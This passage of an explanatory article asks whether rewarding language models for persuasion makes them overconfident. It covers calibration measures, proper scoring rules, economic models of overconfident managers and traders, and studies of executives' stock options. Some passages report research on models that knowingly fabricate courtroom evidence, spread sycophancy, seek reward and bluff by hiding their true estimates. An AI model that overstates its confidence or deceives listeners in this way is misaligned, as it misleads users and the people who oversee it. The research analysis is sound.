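# Does training AI models to persuade make them overconfident about themselves?

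## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is overconfident when it states or implies a higher probability of being right, or of succeeding, than its actual rate of doing so. Psychologists and economists have studied overconfidence in people for decades, partly because people who overrate themselves may have an advantage in contests for promotion, clients or votes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now compete for approval too. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that developers train leading models for work that requires persuasion, such as negotiating and running a company.

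Suppose a shop uses a language model to sell home routers and trains it with a reward for each sale. A customer complains that video calls keep dropping. A new router fixes this problem for 60% of customers who have it. Before training, the model writes that the router fixes the problem for somewhat more than half of buyers. After training, it writes that the router "will" fix it.

Training may have changed only the model's wording. If so, an engineer who asks the model, with no customer involved, how likely the router is to help will still get the answer 60%. Training may also have changed that answer, for example to 90%, so that the engineer now gets the same inflated picture as the customer. The change could also reach the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To check, researchers can fit a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to predict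 whether the model represents a statement as true, and compare its outputs before and after training.

Expressed confidence, reported belief and internal representation are three different quantities. Expressed confidence is how sure a text sounds to its audience, through wording, tone or a stated number. Reported belief is the model's answer when someone asks how likely a claim is to be true. The internal representation is whatever the activations encode about the claim, which a probe measures only indirectly. The fix depends on which of these has changed. If only the sales talk has changed, the shop can ask the model for its estimate and print that beside the offer. If the reported belief has changed too, the shop has to look inside the model or check the model's claims against what happened to earlier buyers.

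Even a direct question about confidence can be ambiguous, because being able to defend a claim is different from believing it. A barrister may be able to defend a client well while thinking the client is probably guilty. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) therefore ask a model two questions about each answer it gives: how likely the answer is to be factually correct, and how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. They treat the first reply as belief and the second as commitment, and measure the gap by subtracting belief from commitment. They caution that neither self-report directly establishes an internal belief state. The same caution applies to every study that relies on self-reports.

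A further signal is the probability the model assigns to each word, or piece of a word, as it writes. Customers see only the text, not these probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these probabilities, a stated percentage and the hedges in a text are not interchangeable, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

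The seller's self-assessment can also concern two different things: its chance of being right or its chance of succeeding at a task. A model may correctly estimate that the router works 60% of the time and still greatly overrate its chance of closing the sale.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so a single outcome, such as one router failing, can't show whether a forecaster who said 60% is calibrated.

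Suppose the model advises ten customers, and the router fixes the problem for six of them. The table compares four ways of stating the chance that the router will work.

| What the model states | Average stated probability | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for everyone | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| "Will" for everyone, read as 100% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
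| 80% for five customers (four cured), 40% for the other five (two cured) | 60% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 100% and 60% for the same two groups | 80% | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The model that gives everyone 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which customers should buy. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. The model that separates an 80% group from a 40% group has some discrimination. Adding twenty percentage points to each of its probabilities makes it overconfident but doesn't change its discrimination.

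Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the distance between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the claims into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $|B_m|$ is the number of claims in it, and $N$ is the total number of claims. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the result depends on the choice of bin boundaries. A forecaster can also push it towards zero by always stating the overall success rate. Because the formula takes absolute values, an underconfident model and an overconfident one can get the same ECE. Showing overconfidence therefore requires reporting the sign of the gap, calculated as stated probability minus actual rate.

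AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on models' confidence before and after they reason, reports AUROC alongside the other measures because an estimator can be calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures. Psychologists call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", and Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models in *Metacognition in LLMs*.

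### A score that makes honesty pay

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes that the score penalises poor calibration and poor discrimination together. This is why the first and last rows of the table tie at 0.24, though one model gives calibrated figures but cannot sort customers and the other sorts them but inflates every figure.

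If a claim has true probability $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected Brier loss is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q=p$. For the router, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average and stating 100% costs 0.40.

A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected reward of a forecaster who announces $P$ while believing $Q$. The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q)\ge S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P=Q$. The Brier score, with its sign reversed to make it a reward, is strictly proper.

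The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who played the scoring system instead of studying the weather. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. His scale runs from 0 to 2 because he counted the error once for rain and once for no rain; the version in the table above runs from 0 to 1. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and stated 30% each time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale.

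A commission per sale has no such safeguard. If the chance of a sale rises with the confidence the seller expresses, the expected commission is highest when the seller expresses complete certainty, whatever the router's true success rate. That rate could still affect the seller's reward through refunds, complaints or lost repeat business, but only if the firm counts them.

### Three things people mean by overconfidence

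Research on people uses "overconfidence" for three faults, which Moore and Healy (2008) named separately in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one actually did, as when a student believes she answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but got three. Overplacement is rating oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class although half the class beat it. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. People show it when they answer many questions, such as the length of the Nile, with ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, but the ranges contain it much less than 90% of the time.

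The three kinds of overconfidence can occur separately. A student who scored three may guess that she scored five and everyone else scored seven, so she overestimates her own score but places herself below the class. A sales model would show overestimation if it predicted that it would make eight sales and made five. It would show overplacement if it predicted that it would outsell a rival that in fact sells more.

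The usual experiment cannot separate all three kinds of overconfidence. People choose between two possible answers to a question, then estimate how likely they are to be right. Moore and Healy point out that in this design, being too sure of an answer is both overestimation and overprecision. To separate the two, they recommend asking about performance over a whole set of questions. Calibration tests of language models mostly pair one stated probability with one answer, so they have the same problem. They also don't measure how a model ranks itself against others.

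### How reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Lambert (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The thermostat earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its 70°F target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. An algorithm then adjusts its switching rule to favour the actions that earned points. Over many rounds, the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, without anyone having to write that rule.

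For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the adjustment changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what it writes. The algorithm samples replies, scores them and makes the wording of the better-scoring ones more likely. If replies with "will" sell more routers than replies with "usually", the model learns to write "will" more often.

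A persuasion reward is a training signal that pays for a listener's change of belief, purchase, vote or verdict, where the listener may be a person or another model. Wei and colleagues use one in a courtroom game built from historical London trials. The model in training plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince a model playing the juror. Its reward is

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's probability of conviction at the start, $\mu_3$ the probability after the third turn, and $r_f$ a score for correct format. No term depends on whether the prosecutor's statements are true, or on how likely the prosecutor would say they were if asked in private. This cuts both ways. Nothing in the reward holds private estimates in place, and nothing pushes them upward directly either. If they rise, the rise has to come as a side effect, for example because the same weights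 produce both the courtroom speech and the private answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts such choices with a score. Finally they apply reinforcement learning to the first model, with the reward model's scores as the reward. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

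$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The reward model learns whatever the raters responded to. If they tended to choose the answer that sounded more confident, sounding confident would raise the score, whether or not the answer was right. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how much training can change the model to raise its score.

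Best-of-n selection uses the reward model without further training. The system generates n candidate replies and sends the one with the highest score. With large n, this optimizes the same objective as reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, as *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) explains, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the router shop used best-of-n and its messages grew more boastful, the model's private estimate, requested separately and without selection, could not have changed.

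### Selection, learning and display

More generally, a successful seller can be overconfident for several reasons, and only some of them involve the seller changing their mind.

One route to overconfidence is selection among agents that don't change. A firm might have a hundred salespeople whose opinions of themselves stay fixed. If those who overrate themselves sell more, or take bigger gambles and sometimes win big, the firm will promote many of them when it promotes its top ten. The managers will then be more overconfident than the staff, although nobody became more overconfident. A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one that sells best is selecting in the same way.

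Learning from reward happens within a single agent. A salesperson whose boasts keep winning sales may come to believe them, and people may persuade themselves of a position just because they have to argue for it, which psychologists call self-persuasion. For a model, the equivalent would be a change in its weights that makes its reported belief about itself, or its internal representation of itself, more favorable along with its sales talk.

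Deliberate display does not change the speaker's own estimate. The seller knows the figure is 60% but says "will" to make the sale. Wei and colleagues make a similar distinction for invented evidence. They call it deception when the model recognises that its claim has no support, and hallucination when it does not. To tell the two apart, they ask the model whether a claim it made up is true, once outside the trial and once back in the prosecutor's role.

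The evidence on these routes comes from very different sources. Formal models can show when people who overrate themselves are more likely to succeed, and whether the advantage lasts once others recognise the overrating, but not how often those conditions hold. Records of managers and traders cover whole careers with real money at stake, but they rarely include how people privately rate themselves. Economists therefore infer this from behaviour, such as how long a chief executive holds on to company stock options. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa (2020), in *Overconfidence in Labor Markets*, caution that choices also reflect other things, such as a taste for risk. It is also hard to separate selection from learning in these records, because the people at the top have been through both.

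Experiments on people can separate the routes better. A researcher can randomly assign some participants to persuade others, then ask everyone for a private estimate and pay them for accuracy using a proper scoring rule. A boast that was only for show should disappear when participants are paid for accuracy. These experiments cannot settle whether a language model responds to incentives as a person does, since a person has a self-image to protect and a model may have nothing comparable.

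Researchers can save a copy of a model from before training and ask both versions the same questions, which is impossible in studies of managers. These experiments show how a reward for persuasion changes a model's text. In debates, researchers can also compare a model's forecast of its own success with the verdict. To test whether the change extends beyond the text, they can ask the model about its beliefs and commitments outside the argument, or use truth probes, which do not rely on the model's own account. Calibration has been measured before and after RLHF on many more questions, but RLHF rewards general approval, and persuasion is at most part of that. Rewards based on the Brier score instead train models directly for accurate confidence.

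## Formal models of when success rewards overconfidence

### Promotion contests

Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, model a board that wants to promote its most able manager but can't observe ability, so it judges managers by their results. In their model, an overconfident manager is more likely than a rational one to become chief executive, despite sometimes making investments that destroy value. The board promotes the overconfident manager deliberately, while trying to maximise the value of the firm.

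Overconfident managers in the model underestimate risk, so they take projects that a rational manager would reject as too dangerous. Their results therefore vary more, with more big successes and more big failures. The board then promotes the manager with the best result, who in a large group is probably someone whose results vary a lot.

This can happen even when everyone is equally skilled. Suppose a firm has 1,000 cautious managers and 1,000 risk-takers. Payoffs in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the cautious managers and 2 for the risk-takers. The firm promotes everyone with a payoff above 2. That is two standard deviations above average for a cautious manager but only one for a risk-taker, so about 2.3% of the cautious managers and 15.9% of the risk-takers qualify. The firm therefore promotes about 23 cautious managers and 159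 risk-takers, which makes 87% of the promoted managers risk-takers.

Risk-takers also account for 87% of the payoffs below −2, but a firm that looks only at the top of the list doesn't see them. Raising the bar for promotion to 4 increases the risk-takers' share of places to 99.9%, while lowering it to 0 reduces their share to half, so that taking risks gives them no advantage. Cautious managers can compensate with greater ability, but in the original contest their payoffs would need to be a full unit higher on average for them to win promotion as often as the risk-takers.

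Goel and Thakor find that once an overconfident manager is in charge, some overconfidence raises the firm's value but too much lowers it. A risk-averse chief executive turns down good projects that carry some risk, and underestimating the risk offsets this caution. A chief executive who underestimates risk too much takes on bad projects.

An invented example shows how both can happen. A chief executive is considering two projects and has a report on each that estimates its value at 10 million. Before the reports, the firm expected project A to be worth nothing and project B to lose 10 million. Each report should get a weight of 40% and the earlier expectation 60%, so on average A is worth 4 million and B loses 2 million. The chief executive is risk-averse and also subtracts an amount for uncertainty, which is smaller the more they trust the report.

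| Weight given to the report | A, after the risk charge | B, after the risk charge | Accepted | True expected value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (accurate) | 4 − 6 = −2 | −2 − 6 = −8 | Neither | 0 |
| 60% (overconfident) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 − 4 = −2 | A | 4 |
| 80% (very overconfident) | 8 − 2 = 6 | 6 − 2 = 4 | A and B | 2 |

A chief executive who was less risk-averse but not overconfident would subtract less for risk and accept A, but would still see that B loses money. Goel and Thakor likewise find that overconfidence affects firm value differently from lower risk aversion. In their model, overconfident chief executives also invest too little in producing information. The board ends up firing chief executives who are excessively diffident or excessively overconfident, so a level of overconfidence that helps someone get the job can also get them fired.

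### Claiming what others leave

Overconfidence can be beneficial even without a board to impress. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who can each claim a resource worth $r$. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses $c$, and the stronger one gets the resource. If neither claims it, neither gains anything.

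Each individual claims the resource if it thinks it is the stronger of the two. It adds a bias $k$ to its own strength, where a positive $k$ means overconfidence, and it misjudges its rival's strength by an error $v$. In the simpler version of the model, $v$ is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ with equal chance. If $a$ is the individual's true advantage over its rival, it claims whenever

$$a > v-k.$$

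An unbiased individual, with $k=0$, sometimes overrates its rival and walks away from a contest it would have won, and sometimes underrates its rival and enters a contest it will lose if the rival fights. An overconfident individual with $k=\varepsilon$ never walks away from a contest it would win, because its inflated view of itself offsets even the largest overestimate of the rival. But it sometimes claims the prize against a rival who is stronger by up to $2\varepsilon$. Those claims can still succeed, because the stronger rival may hold back. If the rival holds back a quarter of the time, such a claim is worth $r/4-3c/4$ on average, which is positive when the prize is more than three times the cost.

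Johnson and Fowler assume that successful strategies spread, by inheritance or by imitation, and work out which populations are stable. When $r/c$ is above 3/2, everyone ends up overconfident, with a bias equal to the size of the perception error. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and so is an unbiased population if perception errors are small enough. Below 1/3, an underconfident population is stable. An individual with $k=-\varepsilon$ never enters a fight it would lose, which matters most when fights do a lot of harm.

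When perception errors instead follow a bell curve, overconfidence spreads if $r/c$ is above about 0.7, and underconfidence spreads if it is below. Accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at that threshold. At a ratio of 0.8, even the winner of a fight loses more by fighting than the prize is worth, but overconfidence spreads because enough claims go uncontested. The threshold is lower if fights harm the winner less than the loser, and it falls to 0.45 if the winner suffers only a fifth of the loser's harm.

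In Johnson and Fowler's model, somewhat overconfident individuals do better than those with infinite overconfidence or infinite underconfidence. These two extremes correspond to the hawks, which always fight, and the doves, which always retreat, in the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of animal conflict. The best amount of bias grows with uncertainty about rivals, so the model predicts that overconfidence or timidity will be most extreme in unfamiliar situations.

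Rivals never observe $k$ in this model, so the benefit comes entirely from the individual's own decisions about what to claim, not from looking confident. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) added bluffing in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, so that contestants could mislead each other as well as themselves. They found that overconfidence and bluffing can coexist when real capability is high. Since strong contestants may also exaggerate their strength, it is hard to tell from success alone whether someone's confidence is justified.

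### Traders who learn from success, and traders who survive

The managers and contestants above start out overconfident. In *Learning to Be Overconfident*, Gervais and Odean (2001) explain how a trader might become overconfident. Their traders don't know their own ability and learn about it from their results, but they take too much credit for successes.

In a simplified version of the model, a trader is either skilled, with forecasts that come true 70% of the time, or ordinary, with forecasts that come true 50% of the time, and at first thinks both equally likely. Each success should multiply the odds of being skilled by 1.4 (70% divided by 50%), and each failure should multiply them by 0.6 (30% divided by 50%). After five successes and five failures, an unbiased trader puts the chance of being skilled at 29%. A biased trader who multiplies the odds by 1.54 after each success, 10% more than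 is correct, puts it at 40%.

This trader's estimate falls with experience, to about 2% after fifty successes and fifty failures. With a larger bias, it rises instead. If the trader gives each success 50% too much weight, the estimate is 76% after ten forecasts and close to certainty after a hundred, even though half the forecasts were wrong. In this example, the estimate eventually falls if the excess weight is below about 19% and rises if it is above. Gervais and Odean's main prediction is that, for traders who do eventually learn their ability, expected overconfidence rises early in their careers and falls as they come to know that ability better. A successful young trader may therefore be overconfident because of the success, even if the overconfidence did not contribute to it.

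In the model in Hirshleifer and Luo (2001), *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, the market doesn't drive overconfident traders out. Some investors trade for reasons unrelated to an asset's value, because they need cash or react to noise, and push prices away from what assets are worth. Overconfident traders underestimate the risk of exploiting this mispricing, so they exploit it more than rational traders, who are more cautious.

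In the textbook formula, a risk-averse trader's position equals the expected gain per share divided by the product of the trader's risk aversion and the variance of the return. A trader who thinks the variance is half its true value buys twice as many shares. If the extra buying doesn't move the price, the expected profit and the standard deviation of the profit both double. Given the trader's risk aversion and the true variance, the doubled position is no better than staying out of the market. But if people copy whichever strategy made the most money recently, they will copy the overconfident one. Hirshleifer and Luo find that overconfident traders make up a substantial share of the market in the long run.

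Overconfident traders have an advantage only when there is mispricing to exploit. If there are few noise traders, or so many overconfident traders that they correct prices themselves, trading more aggressively brings in less extra profit and still adds risk.

### Believing in order to convince

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed a reason for self-deception that bears more directly on persuasion. Johnson and Fowler quote him as describing it as "hiding the truth from yourself to hide it more deeply from others". *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) develops the idea. Liars may look nervous, and the mental effort of keeping the truth and the lie apart can also give them away. People who believe what they say avoid both problems, and if their claim turns out false, others may treat it as an honest mistake.

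This benefit has a drawback, because people also use their beliefs to make decisions. Suppose a seller who lies about a product gives the lie away with probability $l$ and then loses $L$. A seller who sincerely believes the false claim doesn't give it away but loses $D$ through worse decisions, such as stocking too much of the product. Believing the claim is better for the seller when $lL>D$. It is worse when listeners judge the product by test results and ignore the seller's manner, since sincerity then gives no protection, or when the seller would lose a lot of its own money by being wrong. The theory predicts that people who expect to persuade others will shift their private estimates.

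### What a persuasion reward pays for

Suppose a language model receives a reward of 1 each time it persuades a listener to agree with a claim, and the listener agrees with probability $c$, where $c$ is the confidence the model states. The model's expected reward is then $c$, so it maximizes its expected reward by stating complete certainty, regardless of the true probability $p$ that the claim is right.

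Now add a penalty. When the listener agrees and the claim turns out to be false, someone discovers the error with probability $d$, and the model then loses $k$ times the confidence it stated. ($k$ here is the size of the penalty, unrelated to Johnson and Fowler's bias.) The penalty applies only if the listener agreed, which has probability $c$, and it is also proportional to $c$, so the expected reward contains a square:

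$$R(c)=c-dk(1-p)c^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero, and remembering that confidence can't exceed 100%, gives the best confidence to state:

$$c^*=\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{2dk(1-p)}\right)$$

For a router that works for 60% of customers, the best confidence to state is 100% when $dk=0.5$ and 62.5% when $dk=2$. When $dk=2$, a claim that is 90% likely to be true should still be stated with 100% confidence.

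| True probability | Best stated confidence, $dk=0.5$ | $dk=2$ | $dk=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 28% | 14% |
| 30% | 100% | 36% | 18% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 100% | 62.5% | 31% |
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The weakest penalty, $dk=0.5$, changes nothing, and the stronger ones lower confidence without calibrating it. With $dk=2$, the best confidence to report matches the true probability only at 50% and is too high everywhere else. With $dk=4$, it is too low for claims of middling probability and still too high for claims at 10% and 90%. For the true probability to be the best report, $dk$ would have to equal $1/(2p(1-p))$, which is about 2.1 for a claim with a 60% chance of being true and 5.6 for one at 90%. No single penalty therefore works for all claims, whereas the Brier score always favours reporting the true probability.

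Penalties restore some discrimination. With $dk=2$, the model's stated confidence differs between claims at 30% and at 60%. But it is complete certainty for claims at both 75% and 90%, so a customer can't tell those apart.

The example also assumes that the listener takes stated confidence at face value. A customer who has learned that every seller claims certainty will stop responding to it, and the gain from boasting disappears. A listener model with fixed weights can't learn this during training, so boasting can keep working for the whole run.

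All of this concerns expressed confidence. As in the courtroom game, the model's own estimate of $p$ is not part of the reward. Without a penalty, a model that expresses 100% confidence gets the same reward whether its private estimate is 60% or 100%.

With a penalty, an accurate private estimate increases the model's reward, because the model uses it to choose how much to exaggerate. In the router example with $dk=2$, a model with an accurate estimate states 62.5% and receives an average reward of 0.3125. A model that wrongly puts the chance at 90% states 100% and receives 0.2. Even with an accurate estimate, the model still gets more reward for stating a slightly different figure.

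### How far the human models carry over

Managers compete as separate people, each with one opinion of themselves, whereas a language model in training contains many tendencies that compete with one another. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues for describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations within an AI that influence its actions. Training can select among these patterns, changing how much each one affects the text. For example, the same model may contain one pattern that quotes the 60% figure and another that promises success.

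Whether Goel and Thakor's argument applies depends on how developers use success to train a model. Suppose two styles of sales pitch have the same payoffs as the cautious managers and the risk-takers. If the algorithm rewards each pitch in proportion to its payoff, neither style has an advantage, because their average payoffs are equal. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a different procedure, in which a training loop runs many instances of a model, carries the rewarded ones into the next round and drops the rest. If only payoffs above 2 earn a reward, this procedure works like the promotion contest. If the two styles start in equal numbers and each later round starts with the proportions that survived the previous one, the risky style makes up 87% of the surviving pitches after one round and 98% after two.

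Rewarding each sale can have the same effect when sales are hard to make, because a sale is all or nothing. If customers buy only when a pitch's appeal exceeds 2, the risky style sells 15.9% of the time and the cautious style 2.3%, so ordinary reinforcement learning will favour the risky style. If sales are easier and customers buy whenever appeal exceeds −2, the cautious style sells 97.7% of the time and the risky style 84.1%, so training will favour the cautious style.

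This still doesn't make the model overconfident about itself, because it can learn to write risky pitches without misjudging anything. Goel and Thakor's managers, by contrast, take risks because they misjudge them, so promoting risk-takers means promoting people with mistaken beliefs.

Johnson and Fowler's mechanism requires that competitors can choose whether to enter a contest. An AI agent that bids for jobs or decides when to concede a debate has that choice, but a model instructed to sell routers does not. If failed bids do it little harm, an agent that overestimates its ability could win jobs that a rival with a more accurate view of itself would not bid for.

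In Gervais and Odean's model, traders become overconfident because they give their successes too much weight. Common reinforcement learning methods have no such rule. They compare each reply's reward with an average, so they weigh failures in the same way as successes. Developers could still reintroduce the bias through the data, for example by training a model only on transcripts of completed sales, which leave out the pitches that failed.

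### When self-assessment would change too

Rewarding a model for persuasion can shift its self-assessment if the reward applies directly to that assessment, if what the model learns generalises to it, or if believing its own claims helps the model argue.

The reward directly affects the model's self-assessment when the model has to state it to the listener. A customer might ask the sales model how sure it is, and an answer of 95% might sell more routers than an answer of 60%. Training then reinforces inflated answers to a question similar to one an engineer would ask in private. The model could still answer the engineer differently, since the two conversations don't look alike.

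Learning generalises when training on one task changes behaviour on another. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for such changes. They call any measurable property of a model's replies or activations a trait. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait that goes with a given reply, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that reply. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

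$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The covariance is positive if replies with more of the trait become more likely. The other term measures how the amount of the trait in the same reply changes after the step. It is zero for any trait measured from the text alone, but it can matter for a truth probe, because training may change the model's activations for the same words.

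Suppose that, when an engineer asks in private, 20% of the model's answers say the router almost always works. A step of sales training makes these answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely. The covariance is 0.04, so the share of inflated answers rises from 20% to 24%, even though nobody rewarded any private answer. The equation doesn't predict these factors. They depend on how far the weights that produce sales pitches also produce private answers, which only an experiment can show.

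Soubki and colleagues ran such an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across training runs. They then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

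The reward wasn't explicitly for agreement, but agreement spread because it often went with correct answers. Confidence could spread in the same way. If sincere-sounding certainty goes with sales, training may reinforce whatever in the model produces it, including a higher private estimate. But this might not carry over to an engineer's private question, which looks quite different from a sales conversation. The test questions that showed agreement spreading closely resembled the training questions.

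Evidence on wider generalisation is mixed. Samyani and Jozdien (2026, *Beneficial Trait RL*) used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness about the model's own thinking. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the traits also improved in subjects outside the training data. The same method gave much weaker results in other models. They attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room for improvement.

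The remaining possibility, that believing a claim helps the model argue for it, is Trivers's theory applied to machines. A model that writes text has no face or voice that could reveal disbelief. It might still argue less well for a claim that contradicts its own estimate, for example by hedging in a pitch or contradicting itself when questioned. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model whose reasoning starts from the assumption that the router works may write a better pitch.

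*Physics of RL*, a post, uses a mathematical toy model to show what it would take for such a pattern to spread. The post divides an AI model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about getting reward and those in which it uses a task-specific habit. On a single task, reward-seeking reasoning can win out over the habit if it performs better from the start or if the model gets better at it quickly enough. With more tasks, it gains a further advantage if the skill carries over from one task to the next. The post therefore hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The toy model assumes, among other things, that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which the post calls unrealistic.

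*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This offers a way to test arguments of this kind. They confirmed the framework in experiments with different training set-ups and models.

If the hypothesis about varied training is right, the range of products should matter in the router shop example. A model that sells only routers can learn to write "will" about routers without changing more broadly. A general strategy is more useful to a model that sells a thousand products and also debates and negotiates. One such strategy is to become convinced of whatever it has to argue. Another, much closer to reward-seeking, is to work out what will convince the listener and not reveal its own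 estimate. Varied training could therefore teach a model to bluff as easily as it could lead the model to believe its own claims.

Whether training favors bluffing or sincere overconfidence depends partly on whether discovered errors are penalized. If they are, bluffing earns more reward, because a bluffing model can identify its weak claims and tone them down. If they aren't, and believing a claim doesn't make the model more persuasive, both strategies earn the same reward. The outcome then depends on how common each strategy was before training and how readily it carries over to new tasks.

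## Records of managers and traders

Companies rarely ask executives how likely a project is to succeed and then check the answers, but public records show how executives handle their own money. A large part of a chief executive's pay comes as stock options, which give the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. If that price is $60 and the shares now trade at $100, an executive who exercises an option and sells the share makes $40. Waiting might bring more, but a fall in the share price could wipe out the gain, and the executive's job and reputation already depend on the same company. A cautious executive would therefore cash in early to reduce that risk. Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, classified chief executives of Forbes 500 companies as overconfident if they persistently failed to do so.

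These executives also invested differently from others, spending heavily when the company had its own cash and cutting back when it would have had to raise money from outside. Malmendier and Tate attribute this to the executives overestimating the returns on their projects. An executive who thinks the market undervalues the company will see selling new shares as selling them for less than they are worth.

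Later studies use several versions of the measure. "Longholder" identifies chief executives who still hold options in the year they expire, even though exercising them would bring a gain of at least 40% of the fixed price. "Holder67" requires a gain of at least 67%, as in the example above, but the options don't have to be about to expire.

### Other reasons to hold options

Executives who hold options risk their own money, so holding them is better evidence of what they privately believe than a boast in an interview. But Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, point out that there can be sensible reasons to hold options. Executives may want to postpone tax, or may have hedged the risk elsewhere. Their boards may forbid them to exercise, or they may know good news that the market doesn't. Holding options can also be a form of persuasion. Kaplan and colleagues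 cite research in which a chief executive's heavy exposure to the company signals commitment and helps win the support of employees and suppliers. An executive with an accurate view of the company might hold options for that reason.

Kaplan and colleagues examined what kind of person the Longholder measure identifies, using a consulting firm's ratings of more than 2,600 candidates for top jobs, each interviewed for about four hours. Of these candidates, 67 went on to run public companies, and nine of the 67 were Longholders. The nine scored lower on general ability, analytical skill, organisation, listening and openness to criticism. Less able people may overrate themselves more, or they may be worse at working out when to exercise an option, and nine people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

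Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek found a more serious problem with the measure in *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?* If the measure captures a lasting trait, people should keep their classification when they change employers. Of 35 chief executives with at least three years of data at each of two companies, 57% counted as overconfident at one and not at the other. Classifying them by coin toss at each company would produce a change about half the time. In a group of 635 executives, 41% changed. They tended to hold their options at companies with strong cash flow and good growth prospects and to cash them in at weaker ones.

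Some switching is inevitable, because a person near the 67% threshold can cross it without changing much. Options also gain value only if the share price rises, so an executive at a struggling company may never be able to qualify as overconfident. Even so, the result makes it risky to treat the measure as a personality test.

### Who gets promoted

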